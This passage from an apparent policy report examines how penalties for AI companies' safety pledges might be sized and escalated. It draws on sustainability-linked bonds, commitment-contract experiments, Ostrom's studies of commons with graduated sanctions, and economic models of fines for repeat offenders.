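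*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) works out when such a bond gives a company a reason to act. The company's effort must cost less than the expected penalty it avoids, discounted for delay. Suppose that missing the target would cost €10 million, and that new equipment would raise the chance of hitting it from 50% to 90%. The equipment then saves 40% of €10 million, or €4 million, in expected penalties. A company that would have to pay €50 million for the equipment will risk the penalty instead.

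The issuer of a sustainability-linked bond agrees to pay a higher interest rate if it misses a set target. These increases, called step-ups, are mostly small. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, collected 441 of these bonds and found that the most common step-up by value was a quarter of a percentage point, or €2.5 million a year on a debt of €1 billion. They also compared 145 of the bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. Investors accepted a lower interest rate on the sustainability-linked bonds, which saved the issuer $7.1 million on average. The full penalty for missing the target averaged $4.1 million, so an average issuer could pay all of it and still save $3 million.

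Other researchers find a smaller advantage. According to Berrada and colleagues, *Pricing of sustainability linked bonds* (Feldhutter et al., 2024) estimated that the bonds yielded only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points less than ordinary debt when investors later traded them. The discount that Kölbel and Lambillon measured was large in 2021 and had vanished by the first half of 2022. But Berrada and colleagues also found that 36% of the bonds sold for more than they would have been worth if the company had been certain to miss its target, so the companies that issued them gained even if they missed it.

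Kölbel and Lambillon also found no clear link between the size of the step-up and the interest rate that investors accepted at the start, so a company had little to gain by choosing a larger penalty. The penalty goes to the investors, so if they expect a company to miss its target, they should pay more for its bond to get the extra interest. The company then recovers its expected penalty in advance. The savers and smokers got nothing back because their penalties went to charity.

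Late target dates weaken many of the penalties further. In November 2020 the cement maker Holcim borrowed €850 million until 2031, agreeing to an unusually large step-up of 0.75 percentage points in its interest rate if it missed a target for 2030. The higher rate would apply for only about one year and add €6.4 million in interest. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found the same pattern across 208 bonds. The target date came on average 57% of the way through the bond's life when missing the target raised the interest rate, but only 36% of the way through when hitting it lowered the rate. Bonds with larger step-ups also tended to have later target dates. Cutting emissions takes time, which could justify late deadlines, but that doesn't explain why companies set earlier ones when they stood to gain from meeting the target.

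Some issuers also kept the right to repay their bonds early, close to the target date, which would let them avoid most of the penalty. Companies with weak credit ratings used this option most, while heavy polluters tended to favour late target dates. Early-repayment rights are also common in ordinary corporate bonds, so including one does not by itself show that a company planned to avoid the penalty.

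Investors have long complained that the targets are too easy. The Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainable Debt Global State of the Market 2025* reports that 40% of the sustainability-linked debt issued in 2025, by value, met the organisation's criteria, the highest share it had ever recorded. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* relays the argument that step-ups are too small to matter to borrowers and that companies are unlikely to miss the targets anyway. Some companies do miss, and GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argues that this is a sign the targets were harder than critics thought. Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition* reports that four of the 17 bonds analysed in 2024 by the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research group, had missed their targets. Companies failed much less often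 than the savers and smokers did, but without knowing how hard the targets were, it is unclear whether they kept their commitments better or set easier ones.

### What issuers did after missing

Companies that missed the targets in their sustainability-linked bonds owed extra interest under the bond contract. Greece's Public Power Corporation missed an emissions target in 2022, which S&P Global (2023) estimated would cost it about €4 million in extra interest. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that Enel later missed an emissions target too, which raised the interest rate on ten bonds by a quarter of a percentage point. Those bonds made up about a third of Enel's €29.5 billion in sustainability-linked debt, so the increase comes to roughly €25 million a year. No AI company's safety framework has produced an automatic payment like this.

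The companies mostly blamed outside events. Enel had planned to move from coal to gas before Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed European energy policy, according to Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work*. The Swiss power producer Axpo missed its renewable energy goals by 34% and blamed slow approvals and geopolitical instability (IPE, 2025). Air France-KLM cited late aircraft deliveries and longer flight routes. Some of these explanations are reasonable, but a company owes the same step-up whatever its reason for missing the target.

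It is less clear whether paying made the companies try harder afterwards. A portfolio manager quoted by Sustainable Investor considered the penalties too small for large companies and thought the real deterrent was higher borrowing costs in future. In the first section's model, the loss of reputation, *R*, would then matter more than the penalty, *F*. Companies are also likely to respond by promising less. Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025) reports that more than 250 bonds reached a target deadline in 2025, compared with about 24 the year before. After some issuers missed their targets, IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicted that issuers would set more realistic goals. Many have stopped issuing the bonds. According to AFME's *ESG Finance Report* (2026), European companies and governments issued only €0.52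 billion of them in the first quarter of 2026, almost 90% less than a year earlier.

The best evidence in favour of the bonds comes from Berrada and colleagues, who compared issuers with other companies before and after the bonds came out. Issuers went on to cut their emissions per unit of revenue about 7 percentage points a year faster, against an average rate of about 6%. The researchers conclude that the typical penalty was large enough to work. They may be right, but the two groups' percentage cuts in total emissions looked similar. A company that already plans to clean up also has more reason to issue such a bond, since it expects to avoid the penalty, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the bond from the effect of the plan.

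### From savers and borrowers to AI companies

A saver's contract is meant to help the saver, but a safety pledge is meant to protect other people, who care whether the company does its testing and need not mind if it pays a fine. Judged by whether behavior changed, the experiments look better than the default rates suggest. In all three, the average person saved more, smoked less or exercised more, and even a weak penalty worked better than none. However, an average improvement is less valuable when a single failure can do great harm.

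The finding that self-chosen penalties tend to be too small holds for people and for firms, but probably for different reasons. The savers seem to have misjudged themselves. Large borrowers have staff who can calculate what a step-up will cost, and the habit of pairing bigger penalties with later dates looks more like calculation than error. An AI company has the same kind of staff and the same reason to want credit for a penalty that it will hardly feel. Better information might cure overconfidence, as it partly did at the gym, but would do nothing about a company that chose a small penalty on purpose. In that case someone else has to set the amount, or at least a minimum that is high enough to matter. (A group of competitors might also vote on it, which a later section considers.)

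The present-bias model fits companies less well because it describes one person, while a company's leaders change and its shareholders pay the penalty. The gym members' *β* of 0.55 therefore should not be applied to a firm. A new chief executive who never agreed with the pledge may treat the penalty as one more business cost. Boards can make the penalty more personal for executives, for instance by tying their pay to the pledge. Investors could press a firm to keep the pledge or to break it, since they dislike penalties but may also want an early release.

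Temptation is also harder to predict for an AI company than for a smoker. A smoker's craving is fairly predictable, and someone who has tried to quit before can learn how strong it is. An AI company's temptation comes largely from its rivals, and can jump overnight when one of them releases a better model. Enel is the closest parallel, because the war changed the cost of keeping its promise while the step-up stayed the same. Even a company that judged its own resolve correctly when it signed could end up with a penalty that was far too small.

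None of these studies tested penalties that rise with repeated breaches. John's bank closed the account at the first default, so a heavier second penalty would never have applied. In the model, a manager who discounts the future heavily also discounts the larger penalties that come later, so the threat of a third penalty may not make up for a tiny first one.

Of these findings, the difference between volunteers and everyone else applies most directly to AI companies. The smokers who signed up were already keener to quit. Companies that issued sustainability-linked bonds were larger, more indebted and more likely to have issued green bonds before. The early White House signatories fit the same pattern. So if half of the leading AI companies accepted a serious penalty and then behaved better than the rest, the reason might be only that careful companies are more willing to sign. The companies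 most tempted to break the commitment would have the most to lose by joining, like the saver who would need an $85 penalty.

Signing may not reveal a company's intentions. Some gym members apparently agreed to contracts because saying yes felt like the right thing to do, and a company invited by a president, with its competitors in the room, faces much more pressure to agree. John, and Giné and colleagues, avoided this problem by offering contracts to a random group and comparing everyone in it, including those who refused, with people who received no offer. That method requires hundreds of participants, but only a dozen or so companies are building frontier AI.

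## Graduated sanctions in shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

For centuries, some villages that share a forest, a fishing ground or an irrigation canal have used rising penalties, which the savers, smokers and bond issuers never faced. Such shared resources are called common-pool resources. Many people draw on them, it is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Sharing one creates a social dilemma like the one the two racing companies face in the first section.

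The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the commons* (1990) compared mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines. Some had managed their own resource for 500 years or more. The users watched and punished one another, or paid guards who answered to them. A first offence usually brought a light penalty, and repeat offenders faced heavier ones.

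### Penalties in Japanese and Dutch villages

Ostrom takes her most detailed example of escalation from Margaret McKean's research on three Japanese villages. Villagers cut fodder, thatch and timber on common land in the mountains, which they could enter only on days set by the village headman. Most villages hired "detectives" to patrol the land on horseback in pairs. Villagers caught in an occasional breach gave the detectives cash and sake for their own entertainment. The village kept whatever the offender had cut, and he had to pay a fine to get back his tools and horse.

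*The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes the higher steps more fully. If the offence was serious or the apology unsatisfactory, the head of the offender's household or the temple priest had to apologise for him and offer a larger fine. After that, the villagers could cut off social contact, then economic dealings, and finally banish him. They still helped a shunned household with funerals and fires. They sometimes made the shunned person wear a red belt or odd socks to remind others to avoid him.

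Dutch villages wrote down exact amounts. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, collected the rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, and quote three schedules that rise with repetition. (The daalder, gulden and stuiver were coins, the stuiver being the smallest.)

| Common and year | Offence | First time | Second time | Third time |
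|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coevorden, 1617 | Grazing unbranded animals | 1 daalder | 1 daalder more if the animals are still unbranded after eight days | Loss of the animals |
| Exel, 1621 | Keeping too many sheep | 6 stuivers a sheep | 12 stuivers a sheep | An amount to be decided |
| Raalterwoold, 1806 | Collecting manure | 2 gulden | 6 gulden | 12 gulden, and 12 for every later offence |

The fine at Raalterwoold stopped rising after the third offence, so anyone who valued the manure at more than 12 gulden could keep breaking the rule and paying the fine. At Coevorden, the third step removed the animals, so the offender no longer had the means to break the rule again. The Japanese villages could banish offenders for the same purpose.

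### The rules around the penalties

Graduated sanctions are the fifth of eight "design principles" that Ostrom drew from her cases. She called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that a group must meet all eight to survive. Three of the other principles bear directly on whether a penalty works.

One is monitoring by the users themselves or by people accountable to them. Irrigation by turns makes this easy, because the next farmer in line is waiting at the canal and will notice if his neighbour runs over time. Guards elsewhere had a financial reason to be alert. In the Spanish town of Castellón, whoever reported an offence received a third of the fine.

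Another of Ostrom's design principles is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Ostrom thought this helped users write enforceable rules that suited local conditions. She did not think it was enough to secure compliance, because people can easily agree to a rule and then be tempted to break it when they would gain by doing so.

The third is a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Even a rule as simple as "each irrigator must send one individual for one day" to clean the canals leaves room for argument, because a farmer may send a child or count four hours as a day. In Valencia, a water court made up of the canals' elected heads has met outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings for centuries. It hears cases without lawyers and decides on the spot, and the head of the canal involved takes no part in the decision. OpenAI's dispute over the word "autonomy" in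 its own framework was also about how to interpret a rule, but the company decided it alone.

The remaining principles are clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that fit local conditions, a government that lets the group organise itself, and, for larger systems, several layers of organisation.

### Why a small first penalty can work

A fine of a few coins can hardly outweigh what a farmer gains by stealing a turn of water during a dry spell. Simple game theory would suggest a far harsher response. In many models of repeated dilemmas, people cooperate because a single breach would make everyone else stop cooperating for good. No one breaks the rules in such a model, so the threat never has to be carried out. But real farmers make mistakes and have emergencies, and carrying out the threat would ruin the people who had kept the rules. A penalty aimed only at the offender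 avoids this, and a small one also allows for the possibility that the breach was a mistake.

Ostrom's explanation depends on what people learn when somebody is caught. She borrows the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, which Margaret Levi developed to explain why people pay taxes. Most people will keep a rule if they believe that others are keeping it too, but nobody wants to be the only one. An offender who is fined any amount learns that the guards are paying attention, and gets some reassurance that they would probably catch his neighbours too. Everyone else hears about the case and draws the same conclusion.

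A heavy penalty could undo some of this. Someone who normally keeps the rules and breaks them once in desperation may resent a large fine and cooperate less afterwards. The guards also live among the people they punish, so they would have good reason not to report violations if every report led to a ruinous fine.

Records of fines from fifteenth-century Castellón show that guards and farmers brought 441 successful charges in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. About 42% were for taking water or similar offences. Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 households each had around 25 chances a year to steal water, so about 200 recorded thefts come to 0.8% of the opportunities. Even if the guards missed three out of four thefts, the rate would be only about 3%. The authorised fines were high, but people actually paid a few pennies at most.

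In the first section's model, *F* was therefore tiny in Castellón and *p* was fairly high. Most of the deterrence must have come from something else, such as the embarrassment of being caught (*R*) or the prospect of worse penalties later. The records give little indication of which mattered more. Fines varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means, but Ostrom does not report that they rose with each repeat. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year never appeared in the book again. A light fine may have reformed them, or they might not have reoffended anyway. Castellón is good evidence that small fines and close monitoring can go together with high compliance, but much weaker evidence for escalation.

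### Experiments with shared resources

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of penalties from other influences in a village. In a common-pool game, each participant decides how much to take from a shared resource. Taking more raises that participant's earnings but lowers the group's total.

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner used such a game in 1992 to study agreements with and without sanctions. Participants could talk to one another and decide whether to use sanctions, as Ramalingam notes in *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (2014). Ostrom reported in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), that letting people communicate was enough to reduce overharvesting and raise their joint earnings. Game theorists would expect talk alone to have no effect, since anyone can promise restraint and then take more.

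A promise without a penalty can therefore change behaviour, which is some encouragement for the pledges that AI companies have signed. But a participant who breaks a promise in a laboratory experiment earns only a little extra money, while a company that releases a model early may gain an important customer or a lead over its rivals.

van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated and strict sanctions directly. Participants in their common-pool game could sanction each other for taking too much. Under the graduated system, the severity of the punishment depended on the offender's history of overuse, which is the kind of escalation that a penalty schedule for AI companies would use. Under the strict system, the history made no difference. The experimenters also varied who decided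 on the type of sanction. In some conditions they imposed it, and in others the participants chose it. They then looked at how much individuals cooperated and how well cooperation held up in the group as a whole.

In the laboratory, graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term. The delay makes sense because a schedule that starts low deters less at first and becomes stronger only against repeat offenders. But a laboratory participant may face the same temptation many times in an hour, while an AI company faces its most important one only when it has a new model to train or release. A schedule that needs many rounds to show its advantage could take years to do so among AI companies, and the early rounds, when penalties are lowest, might include some of the most dangerous decisions.

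The results for chosen sanctions were weaker. Van Klingeren and Buskens found only partial support for the idea that people obey penalties they helped choose more readily than imposed ones because they see them as more legitimate. Letting AI companies vote on a penalty schedule might persuade more of them to sign. The experiment gives less reason to expect better compliance, and the companies might set the penalties too low, as many savers and bond issuers did.

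Participants in this experiment also punished one another directly. AI companies cannot fine a rival in a comparable way, so a pledge would need a third party to impose the penalty. The third party could be fairer or less willing to punish than an angry member of the group.

### Models of other kinds of graduation

Researchers use "graduated" for at least three kinds of penalty: those that rise with the offender's record, with the size of the offence, or with the number of people breaking the rule at the time. Most of the mathematical work concerns the last two. According to *Six Degrees of Graduation*, a review of the law and economics of variable sanctions, the role of the offender's record is one of the least developed areas of theory.

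Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, model fines that depend on how common free-riding is. Members of a group of *N* can each pay towards a shared goal, such as cutting carbon emissions. If fewer than *n* of them pay, everybody loses the rest of their money with probability *r*. Some members also pay a tax to support an institution that fines the free-riders, and it operates only if enough of them do. Over time, people tend to copy whoever is doing better. With *d* free-riders in the group, the fine for each is proportional to

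1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*d* − (*N* − *n*))</sup>)

where *s* sets how steeply the fine rises, and *N* − *n* is the number of free-riders that the group can afford. Take a group of four that needs three contributors, with *s* set at 2 for illustration. A lone free-rider then pays about half of what each would pay if all four were free-riding.

When the risk of disaster was low, groups reached their goal more than three times as often with graduated fines and taxes as with fixed ones. The average fine across all possible numbers of free-riders was the same in both systems, so the difference was not simply due to harsher fines. Graduated fines alone increased the number of contributors but had little effect on how many people supported the institution. Support rose clearly only when the tax was graduated too, so that enforcement cost very little when there was hardly anyone to punish.

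This is evidence that cheap enforcement lasts longer, but it is weak evidence about repeat offenders. In this model, a company on its third breach would pay a small fine if all its rivals were complying, while a first-time offender would pay a large one in a year when breaches were common. The model is also lenient towards a lone free-rider only when the group can meet its goal without that member's contribution. If all four members must contribute, the same formula charges a lone free-rider 88% of what each would pay if everyone were free-riding, which is close to a strict sanction. A safety pledge is more like this second case if one company's dangerous release could do most of the harm.

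Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, tied the penalty to the size of the offence instead. They simulated 2,500 individuals who contributed to a public good in groups of four and could punish members who gave too little. Under strict punishment, anyone who gave less than a threshold received the full penalty, while under graduated punishment the penalty grew with the shortfall. Individuals with low scores were more likely to die, and copies of others replaced them.

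Strict punishment produced more cooperation when individuals always dealt with the same neighbours, and graduated punishment did better when they met random partners. Punishing also uses up the punisher's own resources. Among strangers, a strict punisher repeatedly spends the full amount to discipline people he may never meet again, whereas a graduated punisher spends less on minor shortfalls.

On a simple reading, the model favours strict penalties for the leading AI companies because they are few and deal with each other constantly. But the villages in Ostrom's study were also small and stable, and many of them used graduated penalties. One reason may be that punishers in the simulation benefit when a neighbour dies, because their offspring can take the empty place, whereas villagers seldom gain much from a neighbour's ruin. AI companies could gain a good deal from the ruin of a rival,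 which is a reason to be careful about letting them judge one another.

Couto and colleagues also mention a model by Iwasa and Lee (2013) in which fines that grow with the offence can maximise everyone's combined payoff, though the model leaves out the cost of punishing. Together, these models suggest that the best kind of penalty depends on who interacts with whom, what enforcement costs and how much harm a single breach does, and no general result favours graduated penalties.

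### Mistakes by offenders and by judges

The case for starting with low penalties is stronger when people make mistakes. In the simulations of *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* (2021), individuals cooperated if enough others did, and sometimes erred when they punished. Generous punishment spread at the expense of strict punishment. It preserved more of the group's earnings and helped start cooperation among individuals who were waiting for others to go first.

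The risk of error is another reason to make penalties depend on past violations. Shimao and Nakamaru cite earlier work on criminal law in which the risk of convicting innocent people helps to justify heavier sentences for repeat offenders. Suppose, for illustration, that one company in ten cheats. Each year, a reviewer correctly finds a breach at 50% of the cheating companies and wrongly finds a breach at 5% of the honest ones.

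| Findings against the same company, in consecutive years | Chance that it is really cheating |
|---|---|
| One | 53% |
| Two | 92% |
| Three | 99% |

A severe penalty imposed after one finding would hit an honest company almost half the time, but one imposed after three findings almost never would. A reviewer could therefore impose a small penalty at first, without being sure of guilt, and keep the large ones for companies that are almost certainly guilty.

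The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which is often doubtful for AI safety frameworks. If a reviewer misreads an ambiguous rule one year, the same misreading is likely to produce a second finding the next year, and the company's record will look worse even though the evidence against it is no stronger. A penalty schedule for pledges as vague as the White House commitments would need a way to settle what a rule means after the first finding and before a second one counts, as Valencia's court does within a week.

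### What studies of many commons found

De Moor and colleagues cite two reviews, by Cox and colleagues (2010) and Baggio and colleagues (2016), among the works that link graduated sanctions to robust organisations. Their own results point the other way. Less than half of the rules in the Dutch and Spanish commons had any penalty attached, and graduated penalties were rare:

| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
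|---|---|---|---|
| Number of commons | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules with a penalty | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Sanctions that varied with the circumstances or the offender's status | 1% | 27% | 0% |

All 24 commons were long-lived, so a written schedule of rising penalties was not necessary for survival. Spanish commons more often varied the fine according to who had broken the rule or whether the violation happened at night. Dutch commons used graduated sanctions mainly for immediate threats to the commons. At Coevorden, which used them most, 25 of the 99 graduated sanctions concerned unbranded horses, unburied carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches.

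The count probably understates how often commoners were lenient at first, because informal warnings were not recorded in the archives. It would also omit the Japanese detective who accepted some sake and let a neighbour go. Written penalties do not show what people actually paid either, as the fines in Castellón demonstrate. Even so, De Moor and colleagues have good reason to doubt that formal escalation was as important as many readers of Ostrom have assumed.

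They also found that English commoners, who had less control over their rules because manorial courts set them, relied more on penalties. Commoners who governed themselves may have needed fewer. With only three countries to compare, the effect of self-government is hard to separate from other differences in law and farming.

Studies of present-day commons tend to find that enforcement and good results go together. According to the FAO's account of Tang's survey of irrigation systems, mostly in Asia, farmers routinely kept the rules in 13 of the 14 farmer-owned systems with guards and 5 of the 11 without. But Tang did not control for system size. Among six Himalayan villages studied by Agrawal, those that put more into monitoring and punishment had healthier forests. People still broke the rules routinely, even where monitoring was fairly intensive, and village councils often excused repeat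 offenders who apologised in public. Excusing repeat offenders is almost the opposite of a graduated sanction, though a public apology is also a kind of penalty.

Some groups managed without formal penalties. Salmon fishermen in Teelin Bay, Ireland, took turns at the best spots, and gossip in the pub was apparently enough to deal with the few who cheated. In Marovo, in the Solomon Islands, the response to poaching could escalate from talk to public shaming, demands for compensation and, in the worst cases, expulsion from the kin group.

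None of this shows that graduated sanctions cause people to keep the rules. Trust among neighbours could lead to both high compliance and lenient first penalties, and a village with a productive forest can better afford guards. Successful groups also tend to follow several of Ostrom's principles at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. Ostrom also chose her main cases because they had lasted. Van Klingeren and Buskens avoided these problems in their experiment by controlling the type of sanction. Despite its artificial setting, the experiment is therefore better evidence on the effect of escalation than even a large number of village case studies.

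### Which conditions hold for AI companies

The village cases have four features that make a low first penalty safe and the threat of harsher ones later believable. Frontier AI developers only partly share these features.

| Condition | In the villages | Among frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches are small and frequent | An extra sheep, or water taken out of turn | Holds for duties to report and publish, but not for the release of a dangerous model |
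| Others can see the breach | Neighbours and guards are on the spot | Holds for published documents, but mostly not for security or internal use |
| The harm is reversible | Grass usually grows back | Holds for a late report, but not for stolen model weights |
| The group is stable | Families expect to farm the same land for generations | Holds in part, because the leading companies recur but can leave a pledge easily |

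Duties to publish meet the first three conditions well. The Midas Project says OpenAI omitted its risk tiers for three major releases between June and September 2026. If that is right, these were visible, repeated and correctable breaches, the kind for which a village would use escalating penalties. A public notice in June, a modest fine in July and a much larger one in September would have given the company two chances to correct a mistake before the penalty became serious.

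The evidence on stability is mixed. Four of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023 also signed the accord of September 2026, so a record of breaches could follow the same companies for years. But villagers obeyed partly because they expected their grandchildren to depend on the same land. An AI company that expects the race to be decided within two or three years has less reason to care about penalties that grow with each offence.

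Villages could also make expulsion, the last step, a credible threat. According to the FAO's account, a threat to expel someone is weak if the group would be worse off without the offender, who can then demand forgiveness. This is seldom a problem on an overused commons, because removing one user leaves more for the rest. Expelling a company from a safety pledge leaves the remaining companies worse off, because their rival keeps building models without the pledge's obligations. Ostracism also loses force when people can move away, as the FAO's account says of modern villages, and a company can leave a voluntary pledge without moving anywhere. The harshest penalty for AI companies would therefore have to be one that a company cannot escape by resigning, since otherwise no credible threat would back the small early penalties.

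Ostrom recognised that leniency has limits where a single breach can do great harm and bring the offender a large gain. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, even the water guards were tempted to break the dikes. The villagers had every adult man patrol at night and watch the others until the emergency ended. This prevented a breach by making it almost impossible to hide, without depending on a penalty afterwards. The closest equivalent for an AI company's most dangerous decisions would be inspectors who are present before a model is trained or released.

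## How large penalties must be and how fast they should rise

Without reputation and exit costs, the first section's condition for keeping a pledge is *G* ≤ *pF*, where *G* is the gain from breach, *p* the detection probability and *F* the penalty. The smallest fine that works is therefore *G*/*p*. If a company gains 100 from a breach and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine must be at least 200. Economists have used this condition since Gary Becker formalized the problem of law enforcement in 1968, as Polinsky and Shavell recount in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005).

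### A schedule of 20, 80 and 320

Suppose a firm gains 100 from every breach and has a 50% chance of getting caught each time. The fine is 20 the first time it is caught, 80 the second time and 320 each time after that. The first two fines cost the firm an average of 10 and 40 per breach, so it keeps breaching. The 320 fine would cost it 160 on average, so it stops after being caught twice. Getting caught takes two breaches on average, so the firm expects to commit four before it stops. It would gain 400, pay 100 in fines and keep 300. A flat fine slightly above 200 would have deterred the first breach.

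In this example, the firm commits 1/*p* breaches on average at each fine below *G*/*p*. Raising the first two fines to 150 and 190 would cut its profit from 300 to 60 but wouldn't prevent any breaches. Starting with a warning that carries no fine would add two more breaches on average. The number of steps below *G*/*p* therefore matters more than how steeply the fines rise.

The totals assume that the firm has as many occasions to breach as it likes, values later money as much as money now, and never has its record wiped. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

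| Change to the example | What the firm does | What it keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Breaches until it has two findings against it | 300 in total |
| Each occasion counts 10% less than the one before | The same | 253 in total |
| No fine can exceed 150 | Breaches every time | 25 per breach after reaching the cap |
| The record clears after two occasions of compliance | Breaches on about two occasions in three | 50 per occasion |
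| Each new model restarts the count and offers one occasion | Breaches every time | 90 per model |
| Only three occasions ever arise | Breaches two or three times | 218 in total |

Discounting lowers the firm's total because some of its gains come later, but it doesn't make the firm breach less often. It weakens deterrence more when the fine arrives late. If a firm values money a year from now at 90% of money today, and the authorities take three years to collect, even a flat fine has to be 274 instead of 200.

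If fines are capped below 200, the firm can treat them as the price of violating, and no number of findings will make it stop. Resetting the count after good behaviour weakens the penalties less, because the firm has to comply for a while before the count resets. Restarting the count with each model is much worse, because the firm never faces more than the opening fine of 20.

Escalation can still deter an early breach if the firm's opportunities differ in value. Suppose the firm could gain 40 from a minor breach this year and 100 from a major one next year, and will have no opportunities after that. The fine is 20 for a first finding and 320 for a second. Breaching this year brings in 30 after the expected fine, but it also creates a 50% chance of a record. A firm with a record would have to forgo next year's breach, which would otherwise bring in 90 after the expected fine. The expected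 loss of 45 exceeds the 30 gained, so the firm complies this year, which it would not do under a flat fine of 20.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) show in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* that this effect can make it optimal to treat repeat offenders more harshly. The effect depends on how much the firm cares about the future. If the firm gives next year's launch only 60% of its full weight, perhaps because it expects a rival to have won by then, the threat costs it 27, so it breaches this year as well. Even when the threat works, the firm saves the low first penalty for its most profitable breach, which may also be the most dangerous.

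### The economic case against rising fines

Some economists conclude that fines should fall with each offence. *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2001) considers offenders who have limited wealth and can break the law twice. The enforcer wants to deter both offences while catching as few people as possible, because catching them is expensive.

Suppose a firm has 500 to lose and gains 100 from each of two breaches. If the fine is 250 for each breach, the enforcer has to catch 40% of breaches to deter the firm. If the fine is 500 for the first and nothing for the second, it only has to catch 25%. The firm risks the first fine whenever it breaches, but it owes the second only if it is caught twice, so adding money to the first fine deters more. The prospect of a free second breach isn't enough to make the first worthwhile, because the firm would have to pay 500 to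 get it. In *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model*, Anderson, DeAngelo, Emons and colleagues tested a model of this kind in an experiment and found that falling fines deterred better than rising ones.

The argument is weaker for AI developers. The leading companies could pay most fines many times over, and the law usually limits each fine separately, so reducing the second fine does not allow a larger first one. Emons also assumes that both offences bring the same gain, and notes that a much larger gain from the second might justify escalation. A developer's next model may well be worth more to it than the current one.

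An enforcer might not keep to a falling schedule anyway. In a later paper, *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, Emons (2004) models whether a government that wants the revenue would still let the second offence go free. It would if the gain and the harm were fairly small. Otherwise the best schedule has equal penalties. But Emons's earlier result is still a reason not to make the first few fines too small to deter anyone.

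Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey gives two reasons to punish repeat offenders more when existing penalties are too low. First, the prospect of a higher penalty for later offences helps deter the first one, as in the example above. Second, a record helps identify people who are likely to offend again and therefore need a stronger deterrent. Neither reason applies if penalties already deter every offence they should.

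Their framework counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, so a polluter who gains more than $1,000 by causing $1,000 of harm should pollute and pay the fine. This reasoning makes little sense for an AI disaster too large for the company to compensate its victims, though it may be reasonable for a report published a week late.

The models also support less escalation than the conclusion suggests. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, points out that fines never rise for any one offender in Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 model. A person who offends in both periods pays the maximum each time, and only someone whose first offence comes in the second period can get a lower fine. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, find that heavier repeat penalties can be best in one of their four cases and lighter ones in another.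 In the other two, the offender's record makes no difference. Whether fines should rise therefore depends on the offenders, the mistakes people make and the cost of punishment.

### Reasons to start low

One of the better arguments for escalation is that people make honest mistakes. *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons 2007) adds accidental breaches to the earlier model, which partly reverses the result. Falling penalties are still best when the gain from a deliberate breach is small, but rising penalties are best when it is large. A low first penalty makes honesty more attractive because an honest person who breaches once by accident loses little. This version of the model fits AI developers better, since they may gain a lot from a breach and can easily miss a filing deadline by accident.

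Penalties also have less effect if honest firms are sometimes fined by mistake, because complying no longer protects a firm completely. When the chance of a wrongful finding is *q*, the condition becomes *G* ≤ (*p* − *q*)*F*. With a 50% chance of catching a real breach and a 5% chance of wrongly finding one, the flat fine in the example has to rise from 200 to about 222. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) argue in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence even more than wrongful acquittals if people dislike risk, losses or the conviction of the innocent.

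An honest firm that went through ten such reviews would pay 111 on average under the flat fine of 222, and 19 under the schedule of 20, 80 and 320. But the schedule lets a dishonest firm commit about four breaches. Lawmakers have to decide whether it is worse to fine honest firms more heavily or to let dishonest firms commit those breaches, and the answer is probably different for a missing document than for an unsafe release.

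A low first penalty can also help an enforcer identify persistent offenders. In Miceli's model, some offenders gain a little, some gain more, and no available penalty can deter the rest. A heavy first penalty wastes money on punishing people who will offend regardless. A lenient one saves that money but allows more early offences. If nine offenders in ten are deterrable, leniency is worthwhile only when the harm from an offence is less than a ninth of the cost of imposing a penalty heavy enough to deter those who gain more. Collecting a fine from a company costs very little compared with the harm a dangerous model could do, so this argument gives little support for leniency towards serious breaches.

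Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, argues for heavier penalties for repeat offenses when offenders get better at avoiding detection. If a company learned from its first audit where the auditors look, and its chance of getting caught fell from 50% to 25%, the fine needed to deter it would double from 200 to 400. Miceli notes that enforcers may instead watch known offenders more closely, in which case a lower fine would be enough the second time.

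Reputation gives another reason for fines to rise. Miceli reviews theories in which the first conviction does most of the damage to an offender's reputation. Suppose a company suffers reputational damage of 150 the first time it is caught and only 50 the second time. Fines of 50 and then 150 would keep the total penalty at 200 both times. But if companies suffer as much from their third scandal as from their first, the fine does not need to rise.

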